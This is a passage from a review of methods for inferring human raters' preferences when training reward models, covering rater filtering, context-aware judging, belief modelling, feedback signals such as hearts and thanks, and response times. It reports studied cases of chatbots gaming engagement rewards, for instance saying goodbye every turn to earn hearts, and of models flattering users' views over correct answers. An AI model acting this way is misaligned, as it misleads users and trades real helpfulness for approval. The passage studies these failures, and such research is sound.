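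Repeating items needn't be expensive. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session. In their example, 500 repeats at $0.50 each add $250 to a budget of $5,000. They recommend 15 to 20 random repeats per rater, which is enough for a rough measure of overall consistency. But a rater who shares the majority's view and errs 10% of the time would deviate on only about two of 20 items. To learn whether a rater's deviations are preferences or errors, it would be more efficient to repeat the pairs on which they deviated.

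### What filtering does to atypical raters

Developers often treat a rater's agreement with other people as a sign of quality. OpenAI's 2022 selection of raters relied partly on agreement with its own researchers. Other developers remove disputed items. According to Zhang and colleagues, the original release of HelpSteer2 left out samples with high disagreement.

Filtering by agreement can't distinguish a careful dissenter from a careless member of the majority. For example, a rater who prefers the minority's answer on 30% of pairs and errs 10% of the time will choose the majority's answer on 66% of pairs. So will a rater who always shares the majority's view but errs 34% of the time. A filter that requires 70% agreement removes both. If they judge the same pairs again, the dissenter makes the same choice 82% of the time and the careless rater only 55%. A majority rater who errs 10% of the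 time also scores 82%, so a filter based on self-consistency would treat the two careful raters alike.

The harm from filtering by agreement is easy to miss because the remaining data looks better. In the earlier example, where two of ten raters dissent on every pair, removing those two raises the system's measured accuracy from 80% to 100% without changing any of its predictions.

Filtering by self-consistency can also go wrong if the measure of consistency is poor. Ghafouri and colleagues report in their abstract that removing the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms flips the majority's harm label for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points out of 100. Their appendix supports smaller effects. The 13 points are the gap between the average ratings of the more and less consistent halves of the raters, so removing the less consistent half would move the overall average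 by only about half as much, or 6.6 points.

To label each prompt, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took the majority's verdict. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the consistent half changed the label on 17 of the dataset's 150 prompts (11%), and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. Together, the two counts are nearly 19% of the dataset, which may explain the figure in the abstract.

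Nor does "inconsistent" here mean that someone changed their answer on a repeat. Ghafouri and colleagues calculated a ratio for each rater and topic:

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the topic}}{\text{average variance of equally many of the rater's scores drawn at random}}$$

A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores vary as much within a topic as across topics. Li and colleagues deliberately chose prompts that ranged from harmless to clearly harmful, so a rater who separates mild prompts from severe ones within each topic may have a ratio near 1. A rater who gives 90 to everything about child safety and 10 to everything about finance will have a ratio near 0. Both raters could give exactly the same scores if asked again.

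The less consistent half also rated prompts as less harmful on average, so removing those raters would shift the ratings towards a stricter view of harm. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret these raters' judgements as less stable, but some of the raters may have drawn finer distinctions. Demographic and psychological traits barely predicted the ratio, so the filter probably wouldn't exclude one demographic group more than others. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether the filter would improve a reward model.

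## What can be inferred from a rater's words and circumstances?

A rater's choices don't reveal the reasons behind them, even when they are perfectly consistent. Someone who prefers the more technical of two answers about a drug's side effects may be a doctor or a patient who distrusts simple explanations, and the two could want different answers to the next question. An AI overseer can narrow down the reasons using situational cues, which are signs of a rater's preferences in the conversation or the rater's behaviour or circumstances. Useful cues include what raters say about themselves, how they phrase a request, and how much of an answer they could see or understand.

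### Judging within a stated context

*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) divides a judgement into two steps. The system first selects a context, such as "the person asking is a doctor", and then predicts which answer is better in that context. An ordinary reward model skips the first step, so the context is never stated.

Dividing the judgement also divides the error. Let Δ be the true difference in value between two answers, averaged over the contexts that could lie behind a prompt. In one context z, which has probability p(z), the difference is Δ_z. Hats mark the reward model's estimates. Pitis and colleagues prove that

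$$|\Delta - \hat{\Delta}| \le \sum_z p(z)\,|\Delta_z - \hat{\Delta}_z| + \sum_z |\hat{\Delta}_z|\,|p(z) - \hat{p}(z)|$$

The first sum measures mistakes in judging within each context. The second measures mistakes about which context applies, and gives them more weight where the model predicts that the choice of answer matters more.

Suppose we compare a technical answer with a plain one, and Δ is the technical answer's value minus the plain answer's. The numbers are invented.

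| Who is asking | True share | Estimated share | True difference | Estimated difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 10% | 30% | 2 | 1.5 |
| Layperson | 90% | 70% | −2 | −1.8 |

The true average is −1.6 and the estimate is −0.81, so the error is 0.79. The bound is 0.23 + 0.66 = 0.89, and most of it comes from overestimating the share of doctors. A doctor who hasn't mentioned her job would still get the plain answer if every estimate were corrected, because the true average is also negative. If she mentions her job, the estimate becomes 1.5 and she gets the technical answer.

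This only works if models can judge within a context once they have it. To test that, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in which the better answer depends entirely on the context. In one example, the prompt is a request for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. An essay about nutrition and history is better for a student in a nutrition class, and one about sales is better for a student entering a business competition. People who checked 100 examples of each type agreed with the intended answer at least 95% of the time.

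Without the context, every model scored about 50%, as the design ensures. GPT-4 Turbo scored 90.1% when the context was a one-sentence criterion and 74.8% when it was a longer scenario. A much smaller reward model scored 86.7% and 74.9%, and training on similar examples raised its scores to 98.5% and 96.2%. These are easy cases, because Pitis and colleagues designed them to have a clear answer in each context.

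On real choices from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, context helped far less. The trained model agreed with people 77.2% of the time without any context and 78.1% with a context that GPT-4 had guessed from the prompt and the two answers. The 0.9-point gain suggests that a prompt seldom reveals what the person had in mind. Agreement rose to 90.9% when GPT-4 also saw which answer the person had chosen, but this isn't a fair test of prediction because the context could encode the choice.

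Models can also fail to use context they are given. Pitis and colleagues instructed several models to look for bad examples and rate poor answers higher. On one dataset, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 still rated the normally better answer higher 87% of the time, while GPT-4 Turbo did so 31% of the time.

Without information about an unusual rater, a reward model can predict their choices less accurately than random guessing. GPT-4 Turbo played five invented people and chose between answers as each of them would. Without information about the person, the trained reward model agreed with one of them 78% of the time and with another only 31%. Agreement with the second person rose to 76% when the model received a description inferred from 32 of that person's choices, and to 82% when it received the full profile. Real people may be harder to summarise than characters invented and played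 by a language model.

### When the context is long

Much of a real user's history is irrelevant to a given question. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models and AI judges can pick out the relevant part. They built 288 user profiles by combining 18 sets of values, taken from people's answers to the World Values Survey, with 16 sets of style preferences. Each full profile had about 200 statements about values and four about style. GPT-4o wrote pairs of answers that differed in the values they reflected, in style, or in both.

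The best models chose the matching answer more than 99% of the time when given only the relevant statements from a profile, but less than 75% of the time when given the full profile. The 99% figure is partly a result of how Ghate and colleagues built the test, since they kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 had scored perfectly with the relevant statements. The drop still shows a real weakness, because the full profile contained those same statements.

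In one profile, the user considered God unimportant but held traditional views on raising children. GPT-4.1 Mini chose a faith-affirming answer for this user, perhaps because traditional views on children often accompany religious belief. When it had to reason before choosing, it picked out the statement about God and chose an answer that acknowledged secular alternatives. Reasoning improved GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy by five to six points when the profile included values, but it didn't help Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama 3.1 8B.

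Ghate and colleagues also tested models on conflicts between a user's values and style preferences. One answer matched the user's values in a style the user disliked, and the other contradicted those values in a style the user liked. The prompt contained no information about which mattered more, so neither choice was strictly wrong. All six models favoured style, by an average of 33 percentage points. The preference persisted when the profile contained four statements about values and four about style, so the number of value statements doesn't explain it. A user with strong convictions and a mild liking for brevity could therefore get brief answers that contradict those convictions.

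Developers can also supply context by putting a rater's past comparisons into the prompt. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) calls this the most straightforward way to personalise a reward model. However, it argues for adjusting the model itself to those comparisons at prediction time, so that it better captures which response the rater preferred in each one.

### What a request reveals

People often reveal preferences without stating them. A customer who says "I'd like the JetBlue flight" has chosen a flight and has also chosen to describe it by its airline, when the price or the arrival time might have identified it just as well. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, use both facts. Their system starts with a probability for each set of preferences θ that the customer might have, and updates it after each utterance u:

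$$P(\theta \mid u, \text{options}) \propto P(u \mid \theta, \text{options}) \times P(\theta)$$

The first factor on the right is the chance that someone with those preferences would say those words, given the flights on offer. Lin and colleagues treat it as a mixture of two motives:

$$P(u \mid \theta, \text{options}) = \alpha\, P_{\text{action}}(u \mid \theta, \text{options}) + (1-\alpha)\, P_{\text{reward}}(u \mid \theta)$$

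A speaker with the first motive just wants to get the right flight this time, so the words only need to identify it, while a speaker with the second wants to describe lasting preferences. The weight α, which Lin and colleagues set to 0.5, sets how much the first motive counts.

Suppose the options are a JetBlue flight that arrives earliest, a cheap Delta flight, and an American flight with neither advantage. The customer might care only about flying JetBlue, only about arriving early or only about price, and the system starts by giving each possibility a third. People who want the JetBlue flight, for whichever reason, call it "the JetBlue flight" half the time. With invented figures for the second motive, the update looks like this:

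| Customer cares about | Action term | Reward term | Average | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying JetBlue | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 61% |
| Arriving early | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 33% |
| Price | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 6% |

The action term alone would put the airline and the arrival time at 50% each, since both lead to the same flight. The reward term alone would put the airline at 75%. The mixture puts the airline at two thirds and the arrival time at one third.

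That caution matters if the customer is the exception. Suppose that in the next round a Delta flight arrives earliest, an American flight is cheapest, and the customer asks for "the Delta flight". A JetBlue loyalist would rarely say this. If the average probabilities of this request under the three possibilities are now 0.025, 0.30 and 0.05, the probability that the customer cares about arriving early rises from 33% to 85%.

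Lin and colleagues collected 2,568 utterances from pairs of online workers. One worker in each pair received a made-up set of preferences over eight features of flights and had to convey them to the other. The researchers checked how often the inferred preferences identified the right flight among three new ones, where guessing would be right a third of the time. The mixture was right 59.1% of the time, compared with 52.8% for the action term alone and 57.8% for the reward term alone. Knowing three of the eight preferences exactly and nothing about the rest would have given 60.2%.

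So most of the gain over the action term comes from treating words as descriptions of preferences, and a little more comes from adding the options. Both figures probably overstate how well the method works. Lin and colleagues tested it on the 91 games in which the pairs had communicated best, and the speakers were describing preferences they had just read, which may be easier than describing their own. The system also learns how people with given preferences usually talk, so it will overestimate the loyalty to JetBlue of someone who says "the JetBlue flight" out of habit, whatever their reason for wanting that flight.

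Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, draw conclusions from what raters leave out. If a rater prefers one mushroom to another and mentions only its colour and shape, they infer that weight didn't matter. They then create a new training example in which the two mushrooms swap weights and the rater's preference stays the same. If the mushrooms have six features and the rater mentions two, a single comparison can yield many such examples. The researchers assume only that the unmentioned features were irrelevant to this pair, which is safer than assuming the rater never cares about them.

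It needed fewer comparisons than ordinary training to predict accurately, both on Lin and colleagues' flight data and in a mushroom-picking study with 36 participants. The benefit was greatest when few features mattered. In both studies, though, the researchers had assigned the participants their preferences.

When raters have preferences of their own, silence about a feature is a less reliable sign that it didn't matter to them. People leave out what seems too obvious to mention, and what seems obvious depends on their circumstances. A rater on a low income might praise the clear instructions in an answer about repairing a washing machine but not mention the cost, either because both answers were affordable or because the need to save money seemed obvious. If the answers did differ in cost, the method would swap their costs and record that the rater would have made the same choice.

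### What the rater believed

A judgement also depends on what the rater thought was happening. In a 2017 experiment, researchers tried to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. People judged its attempts from videos and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it seemed to be holding the ball from the camera's angle. A system that assumes these raters saw the scene correctly will learn that they approve of the hand being in front of the ball, even without a grasp.

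Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose crediting the approval to what the rater believed had happened. In their theory, a rater cares about certain features of behaviour and gives each feature a weight R. Every behaviour has true feature strengths λ, and the rater, who sees only part of it or misunderstands it, attributes strengths ε to it. The weights are the same in both cases:

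$$\text{rating} = \sum_{\omega} \epsilon_\omega R_\omega \qquad\qquad \text{true value} = \sum_{\omega} \lambda_\omega R_\omega$$

If developers know ε, they can work out the weights from the ratings and then apply them to what really happened. Suppose a rater gives 10 to a video in which the hand seems to grasp the ball, and 0 to another in which it is visibly only near the ball. In both videos, the hand was actually near the ball but not grasping it. A system that uses only the true features has ratings of 10 and 0 for the same behaviour, so it estimates the value of nearness at about 5 and has no data on grasping. A system that uses the rater's beliefs estimates the value of nearness at 0 and grasping at 10, so it correctly scores the first attempt at 0.

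Knowing a rater's beliefs can't reveal a preference that never affected a rating. Lang and Forré give the example of an evaluator who checks code but misses its security flaws. If the evaluator misses the flaws in every piece of code, the ratings are equally consistent with hating flaws and with loving them. Adding one piece of code with a flaw the evaluator does notice would show which is true. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if the ratings leave no such ambiguity about true values.

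Nobody knows a rater's beliefs exactly, or even the features in which the rater thinks. Lang and Forré therefore ask for less, a belief model that covers the true one. Write Λ for the rule that turns a set of weights into true values and E for the rule that turns it into ratings. The developers' model, marked with hats, covers the true model if for every possible set of weights v in the true model there is a set v̂ in theirs such that

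$$\hat{\Lambda}(\hat{v}) = \Lambda(v) \quad \text{and} \quad \hat{E}(\hat{v}) = E(v)$$

For example, a rater might care about the total length of an answer, while the developers' model measures the introduction and the main part separately. If the model gives both parts the weight that the rater gives to total length, it reproduces every true value. If the rater's impression of the total is also the sum of the impressions that the model attributes to the parts, the model reproduces every rating too, and so covers the rater's model. A model that measured only total length would not cover a rater who likes long introductions but dislikes long main parts.

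If a covering model is also complete, any weights that reproduce the ratings give the true values. But finer distinctions need more varied data. For example, if the introduction and the main part are equally long in every answer the rater sees, we can use the ratings to find a single weight for total length, but not a separate weight for each part.

In theoretical work, Lang and Forré suggest building a covering model from the internal representations of a capable language model, and getting ε by prompting that model to consider the input like "a typical human evaluator". They describe this as the most speculative part of the proposal. They also mention using an earlier, less capable version of the same model instead, which might have the same blind spots as people.

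A system that attributes typical beliefs to every rater can misjudge those who know more or less than usual. Suppose two programs both work, but one has a security flaw that most raters miss. A security expert gives the safe program 10 and the flawed one 2. The system assumes that the two programs looked identical to her, so it can only treat the gap as noise and predicts 6 for both.

The system makes the opposite error with a novice. Suppose most raters would notice that a program crashes when given an empty file, but a beginner doesn't and scores it 10. The system assumes he saw the crash and infers that crashes don't bother him. A chatbot trained on that inference would give him faulty programs, and he would be less able than most users to spot the faults. Developers could avoid both errors by modelling each rater's expertise, but they would have to infer it too, often from the same few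 ratings.

### Why cues fail exceptions

Suppose 90% of people who write tersely want short answers. If a system's only information about someone is that they write tersely, its most accurate prediction is that they want a short answer. This prediction is right 90% of the time, and wrong for every terse writer who wants a long answer. Some of these people may write tersely because they are using a second language or find typing painful.

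A second cue can help identify terse writers who want long answers. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 terse writers want long answers, and that 60% of them ask a follow-up question for more detail, compared with 5% of the 900 who want short answers. Then 60 people who want long answers and 45 who want short ones ask such a question. The system should switch to long answers for all 105, since most of them want long answers.

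| Prediction based on | Want short answers (900) | Want long answers (100) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terse writing | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Terse writing and follow-up questions | 95% | 60% | 91.5% |

Overall accuracy rises by only 1.5 points, so a developer who saw only that figure might decide the second cue wasn't worth collecting. Behavioural cues, such as reactions and response times, can have similarly uneven effects, and so can telling an AI judge the rater's age or education.

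The most accurate prediction may also not be the best basis for action. A system that expects 90% of terse writers to prefer short answers should still give them all long ones if the wrong length harms those who need a long answer more than nine times as much as it harms those who want a short one. The system could also ask users which length they prefer. This would serve terse writers who want long answers better than any inference from style, but users would soon tire of answering a question about every preference.

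### Agreement with a user's stated views

A person's stated opinion is a strong cue to which answers they will like, and reward models learn to use it. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched a user's views. Both people and preference models (another name for reward models) sometimes chose a convincingly written flattering answer over a correct one. The same problem appeared in a widely used product in April 2025, when OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o.

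More recent models don't simply follow whatever views a user professes. In Ghate and colleagues' test, learning either the user's values or their style preferences improved accuracy by an average of about 12 points over knowing neither. But the test counts every answer that matches the user's values as correct, so it can't distinguish good prediction from flattery. One of their example survey statements, "Immigrants increase crime rates", is largely a factual claim. If a test pair depended on that statement, a model would be marked correct for siding with the user regardless of the evidence.

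Whether agreement with a user's view is flattery depends partly on whether the view is relevant to her request. A user who says that eating meat is wrong and asks for dinner ideas will probably prefer vegetarian recipes, so a reward model should score those higher. If she asks how much protein lentils contain, her view of meat shouldn't change the score of any answer. Developers can check whether it does by scoring the same answers with and without the stated view.

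Lang and Forré's equations help when a rater has false beliefs. A user who values accuracy at 10 but thinks Jacob Zuma is still South Africa's president would rate the answer "Jacob Zuma" at 10 and "Cyril Ramaphosa" at 0. Those ratings are the accurate prediction of what he would say, but by his own standard the true values are 0 for Zuma and 10 for Ramaphosa. An overseer should output the first pair of numbers if it is forecasting how people will react to a chatbot, and the second if it is training the chatbot. If developers reward a chatbot for the rating that a misinformed user would give, accurate predictions will train it to flatter him.

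Training on the second pair requires the overseer to have more accurate information than the user. It can usually check facts about office-holders. But a user who says that the bus to her village no longer runs may know something that isn't in any timetable. If the overseer treated her statement as a false belief, it would penalise the chatbot for a correct answer.

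## What can be inferred from reactions and response times?

Situational cues also include users' behaviour, such as clicking a heart under an answer, thanking a chatbot and leaving, or taking a long time to choose. Developers can collect these signs from ordinary use at almost no cost. But the signs depend on users' manners, reading speed and willingness to click as well as on the quality of the answer, so an overseer can misread people who differ in those respects.

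### What a heart predicts

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict which answers from Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, would receive a heart. Users give a heart by holding a finger on a message and choosing the emoji, which they do for about 0.1% of messages.

To choose a signal, the researchers checked how well hearts, thumbs-up clicks and thumbs-down clicks predicted whether new users would still be active in their second week. A 10-point rise in a user's first-day rate of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. The same rise was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up clicks and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down clicks. These are correlations, and people who enjoy chatbots may both give more hearts and come back more often.

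The reward model learned from a million answers, 100,000 of which had hearts. Given two new answers, one with a heart and one without, it scored the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time. It also predicted the behaviour of users as a group. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score for each version's answers to a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when real users tried that version.

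Han and colleagues then trained two chatbots partly on this reward model and tested them on live users, with at least a million prompts for each version. Hearts rose by 9.7% when the reward model had a small weight in training and by 28%, from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages, when it had a larger one. The smaller rise was barely statistically significant, and the calculation treats every prompt as independent. Because one user can write many prompts, the true uncertainty is greater.

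The chatbots became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The chatbots also said goodbye more often. Users often give a heart to close a conversation, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to have one. The share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.0% with the small weight and 2.8% with the larger one. The second chatbot sometimes said goodbye on every turn to a user typing gibberish. Scores from a separate helpfulness reward model fell by 4% with the small weight and 16% with the larger one.

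The reward model gave low scores to some justified refusals, because users seldom react to a refusal with a heart. It was also poor at telling true answers from false ones. Removing unsafe examples from its training data barely helped with refusals, so Han and colleagues used a separate safety reward model to counter the bias.

People who never react are harder to correct for. The training data marks every answer without a heart as 0, whether the user hated it, liked it or has never given a heart to anything. In an invented example, 90% of users want brief answers and give a heart to one in 10,000 of the brief answers they get. The other 10% want warm answers and give a heart to one in 100 of the warm answers they get. Nobody gives a heart to the kind they don't want. If every user receives both kinds equally often, brief answers get 9 hearts per 100,000 and warm ones get 100. A reward model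 that predicts these rates perfectly will score warm answers higher, although most users prefer brief ones. Users who give hearts more readily have more influence on the scores.

### Thanks for a failed attempt

A written reply contains more information than a heart reaction, but politeness can hide the user's opinion. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied a small language model that attempted 30 shopping tasks a day for simulated users in a simulated online shop. Each night, training made it more likely to repeat the attempts a judge had accepted. In some runs, the judge was a second small model that read the user's request and reaction but never saw what the first model had bought.

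One simulated user asked for men's loafers, and the shopping model bought nothing. The user replied "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The judge gave this reply the top score with 92% confidence, so the failed attempt became a training example. In three of five runs, one to three such examples on the first night were enough to lower the shopping model's score on test tasks from about 13 out of 100 to between 0 and 3, and it never recovered. The main reason was that the model had stopped buying things.

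Kongsilp then built a judge that first decides whether the user has given a clear verdict on the result, and scores the reply only if they have. The judge doesn't count sarcasm, silence, "I guess that'll do" or thanks for trying as a clear verdict. On 2,622 recorded reactions, the new judge mistook 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, compared with 15.8% for the old one. The test wasn't fully independent, because Kongsilp had designed both the simulated users and the new judge, and the judge's labelling guide included a reply almost identical to the loafer customer's.

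The stricter judge also missed more real approval, counting 59% of plain acceptances as approval, down from 70%. It provided only about two training examples a day, compared with about 20 when the true outcome was used instead. Four of the five runs with the stricter judge scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, close to the 63 reached with the true outcome, but fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60. Kongsilp doesn't know why, and the lack of examples may be only part of the reason.

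"I guess that'll do" may be high praise from a reserved person, but someone else may say it when giving up. The stricter judge would not detect the reserved person's satisfaction, while a more lenient one would wrongly infer that the person giving up was satisfied. Only the person's earlier reactions could show which meaning is intended, and the judge doesn't receive them.

A user's reaction can't contain information the user lacked, even if the judge interprets it perfectly. In a second set of tests, the model handled customer service for simulated customers who couldn't see whether it had changed their bookings or orders correctly. The judge usually interpreted their thanks correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted had failed. The customers' approval was sincere, but they wrongly believed the model had succeeded, as with the robot hand that only seemed to grasp the ball. For the larger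 of two language models tested this way, the share of test tasks completed fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days.

### What search behaviour says about satisfaction

When users give no feedback, their behaviour is the only evidence of how satisfied they are. In *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how satisfied people were with AI overviews, the generated summaries that search engines show above the list of links. They recorded how long users viewed the overview and the links, which links they opened and for how long, and what they searched for next.

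In ordinary search, spending more than 30 seconds on a page is a sign that the user found it useful. After an AI overview, a visit that long can mean that the overview failed to answer the user's question and the page did, or that the overview answered it so well that the user wanted to read about something related.

To separate such cases, Wang and colleagues give a language model the query, the overview, the user's actions and the text of the pages involved. The model classifies each action as a sign of satisfaction, dissatisfaction or neither, and then predicts a rating from 1 to 5. In training, it receives one reward for predicting the user's actual rating and another for matching a stronger language model's interpretations of the most influential actions.

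The researchers collected 6,589 searches by about 5,400 users of a commercial search engine and kept 1,318 for testing. On those, the predictions correlated at 0.46 with users' ratings, compared with 0.41 for the best conventional behaviour-based method and 0.37 for the best AI judge that saw only the query and the overview. Part of the advantage over the AI judge may come from training, since the judge was not trained on these data. Wang and colleagues' method still came first in a smaller study with 31 participants, where it had no special training either. It reached 0.41, against 0.33 for the best method of any other kind.

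These correlations leave most of the variation in satisfaction unexplained. On the commercial data, predictions were off by 1.1 points on average on the five-point scale. The method identified 29% of ratings correctly when each of the five levels counted equally, compared with 20% for always giving the same rating. The ratings came from users who answered a pop-up questionnaire, so the test doesn't measure how well the method works for people who ignore it.

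### How response time can measure strength of preference

The time a rater takes to choose may show how strong their preference is, which the choice alone does not. In the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists have used since the 1970s, a rater collects evidence about both answers until it favours one clearly enough. The running total of this evidence starts at 0 and moves randomly up and down. The rater chooses the first answer if the total reaches an upper barrier at b, and the second if it reaches a lower barrier at −b.

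The total also drifts in one direction at an average speed v, which equals the difference in value between the answers. A strong preference therefore takes the total quickly to one barrier, while a rater who finds the answers almost equal may wander between the two for a long time. With random movement of standard size, the chance of choosing the first answer and the average time to a decision are

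$$P(\text{first}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2bv}} \qquad\qquad \text{average time} = \frac{b}{v} \times \frac{e^{bv} - e^{-bv}}{e^{bv} + e^{-bv}}$$

The formula on the left is the Bradley–Terry model with a score difference of 2bv, so ignoring response times gives the ordinary reward model. Because the formula depends only on the product bv, choices alone can't separate strength of preference from caution. A rater with drift 1 and barriers at ±1 chooses the first answer 88% of the time, and so does a more cautious rater with half the drift and barriers twice as far apart. But the first rater takes 0.76 time units on average, while the second takes 3.05.

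In another example, 80% of the raters in a group slightly prefer the first answer, 20% strongly prefer the second, and all of them have barriers at ±1.

| | Majority (80%) | Minority (20%) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | 0.5 | −3 | −0.2 |
| Choose the first answer | 73.1% | 0.2% | 58.5% |
| Average time to decide | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.81 |

Raters choose the first answer 58.5% of the time, although the average drift favours the second. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices would estimate the drift at +0.17, which has the wrong sign. However, the minority decides almost three times as fast, and this difference in response times provides the information missing from the choices.

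### What times reveal about anonymous raters

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use this information to estimate a group's average preference without knowing who made which choice. Each rater needs to make only one. Writing z = 1 for a choice of the first answer and z = −1 for the second, their estimate for n raters is

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i \, w_b(t_i)$$

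where t is the response time and w is a weight that depends on it:

$$w_b(t) = \frac{\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \left(\frac{c_k^2}{t} - 1\right) e^{-c_k^2/2t}}{\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} (-1)^k c_k \, e^{-c_k^2/2t}}, \qquad c_k = (2k+1)\,b$$

For fast choices, this is close to b/t − 1/b. With barriers at ±1, a choice made in 0.2 time units has a weight of 4, one made in 0.5 units has a weight of 1, and one made in 2 units has a weight of 0.004.

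Echenique and colleagues prove that these weights give the right average for any mixture of preferences, and that no other smooth function of time does. In the example, the majority's choices have an average weight of 1.08 and the minority's 3.01. The weighted choices average 0.5 for the majority and −3 for the minority, so the overall average is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 3 = −0.2, which is correct.

The formula needs b, which nobody can observe. Echenique and colleagues estimate it from the fastest responses, because even a rater with a strong preference needs time to reach a barrier, and very fast responses become rarer as the barriers move apart. They first calculate an average over all raters, L(λ), in which a large λ makes everything but the fastest responses almost irrelevant:

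$$L(\lambda) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-\lambda t_i} \qquad\qquad \hat{b} = \frac{\log L(\lambda) - \log L(4\lambda)}{\sqrt{2\lambda}}$$

As the number of raters grows and λ slowly increases with it, the estimate of b approaches its true value, and so does the estimated average preference. The same method works for many different pairs of answers if a rater's preferences are a weighted sum of known features and don't affect which pairs the rater sees.

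With unlimited data, a developer could then choose the answer with the highest average value. Methods that use only one choice per rater can't guarantee this, as the worst-case results on Borda count showed. In the admissions example, low-income students would presumably choose Pell Grant information quickly, and their speed would raise its score.

That conclusion depends on speed measuring value in the same way for everyone. People would take $10 over $9 at once, though little is at stake, but might hesitate for weeks between two jobs. The model can describe both cases only if the evidence about the jobs is much noisier, but Echenique and colleagues assume equal noise in every comparison. A fast choice may therefore show that the better answer was obvious, not that it matters more.

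In simulations with up to ten million choices, Echenique and colleagues' estimate kept improving with more data, while the error of the Bradley–Terry estimate levelled off. But the simulated raters followed the drift-diffusion model exactly. The researchers also tested the methods on 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a smaller sum of money today and $10 later. They estimated each person's preferences separately, averaged them, and checked how closely each method recovered that average from anonymous choices.

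Both methods came close. On a similarity measure where 1 is perfect, the Bradley–Terry model levelled off at about 0.993 and the new method reached 0.998. If the preferences for more money and for less delay are drawn together as an arrow, its direction is off by about 7 degrees with the Bradley–Terry model and about 4 with the new method. The improvement was on a simple task with two numbers to compare. Judging chatbot answers also involves reading them, and Echenique and colleagues didn't test their method on such judgements.

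### When slow raters have strong preferences

Response times include the time raters take to read the answers and select a button, as well as the time they spend weighing the evidence. Reading and selecting can take longer for raters who read in a second language, listen to the answers through a screen reader, or use a switch instead of a mouse. Echenique and colleagues show how to estimate and subtract a delay if it is exactly the same for everyone. They leave delays that vary between people to future work.

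Their formulas can be used to calculate the effect of such a delay. In the example with barriers at ±1, suppose that everyone in the minority uses a screen reader that adds one time unit to every response. None of their choices can then have a weight above 0.16, so a method that uses the correct barriers but doesn't account for the delay infers almost no preference from them. It estimates the group's average drift at between +0.37 and +0.40. The true figure is −0.2, and choices alone give +0.17, so using response times makes the estimate worse.

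Differences in caution cause a similar error. Echenique and colleagues prove that when barriers differ between raters, their method finds the narrowest barriers in the group, those of the least cautious rater, and applies them to everyone. A careful rater who checks every claim before choosing would therefore seem to have only a weak preference. If the minority's barriers were at ±2 and the majority's at ±1, the method would estimate the minority's drift at about −0.8 instead of −3. The estimated average would be about +0.24, again with the wrong sign.

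Someone who clicks without reading has the opposite effect. A click after 0.1 time units has a weight of 9, more than twice the weight of a considered choice made after 0.2. If such clicks are random, they cancel out in a large group but add a lot of noise. They can also distort the method's estimate of the barriers, which relies on the fastest responses.

Echenique and colleagues suggest estimating separate barriers for groups that developers can identify, such as people using the same interface. This might help screen-reader users if the system records which raters use screen readers. But the method is attractive mainly because it needs no information about individual raters, and some people would rather not disclose a disability, even to have their ratings interpreted correctly. Second-language readers are also less likely to respond at similar speeds, because their delay depends on their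 fluency and on each answer's length and difficulty.

### Comparing raters only with themselves

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) sorts each rater's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give the faster choices larger score differences. It uses only the order of each rater's own times and doesn't compare one rater's speed with another's. A rater who takes 40 seconds over one pair and 60 over another therefore has the same effect as one who takes 4 and 6.

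Let s₁ to s_k be the score differences for one rater's comparisons, fastest first, each calculated as the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. Training maximises

$$P(\text{order}) = \prod_{j=1}^{k} \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s_j} + e^{s_{j+1}} + \dots + e^{s_k} + 1}$$

The 1 in each denominator represents an imaginary comparison that has no difference in score and always comes last. It keeps the score differences positive, so that the reward model learns which answer the rater chose as well as how quickly. With a single comparison, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

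For example, a reward model might give one rater's two comparisons score differences of 1.7 and 0.5. If the larger difference belongs to the faster choice, the formula gives a probability of 42%. If the larger difference belongs to the slower choice, the probability is 17%, so training will tend to reverse which choice has the larger difference. The Bradley–Terry model gives the two choices a joint probability of 53% in both cases.

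In simulations where raters worked at different speeds, ResponseRank matched the accuracy of an ordinary reward model using 61% to 83% as much data. A method that converted response times directly into preference strengths, without adjusting for each rater's speed, did worse than ignoring the times.

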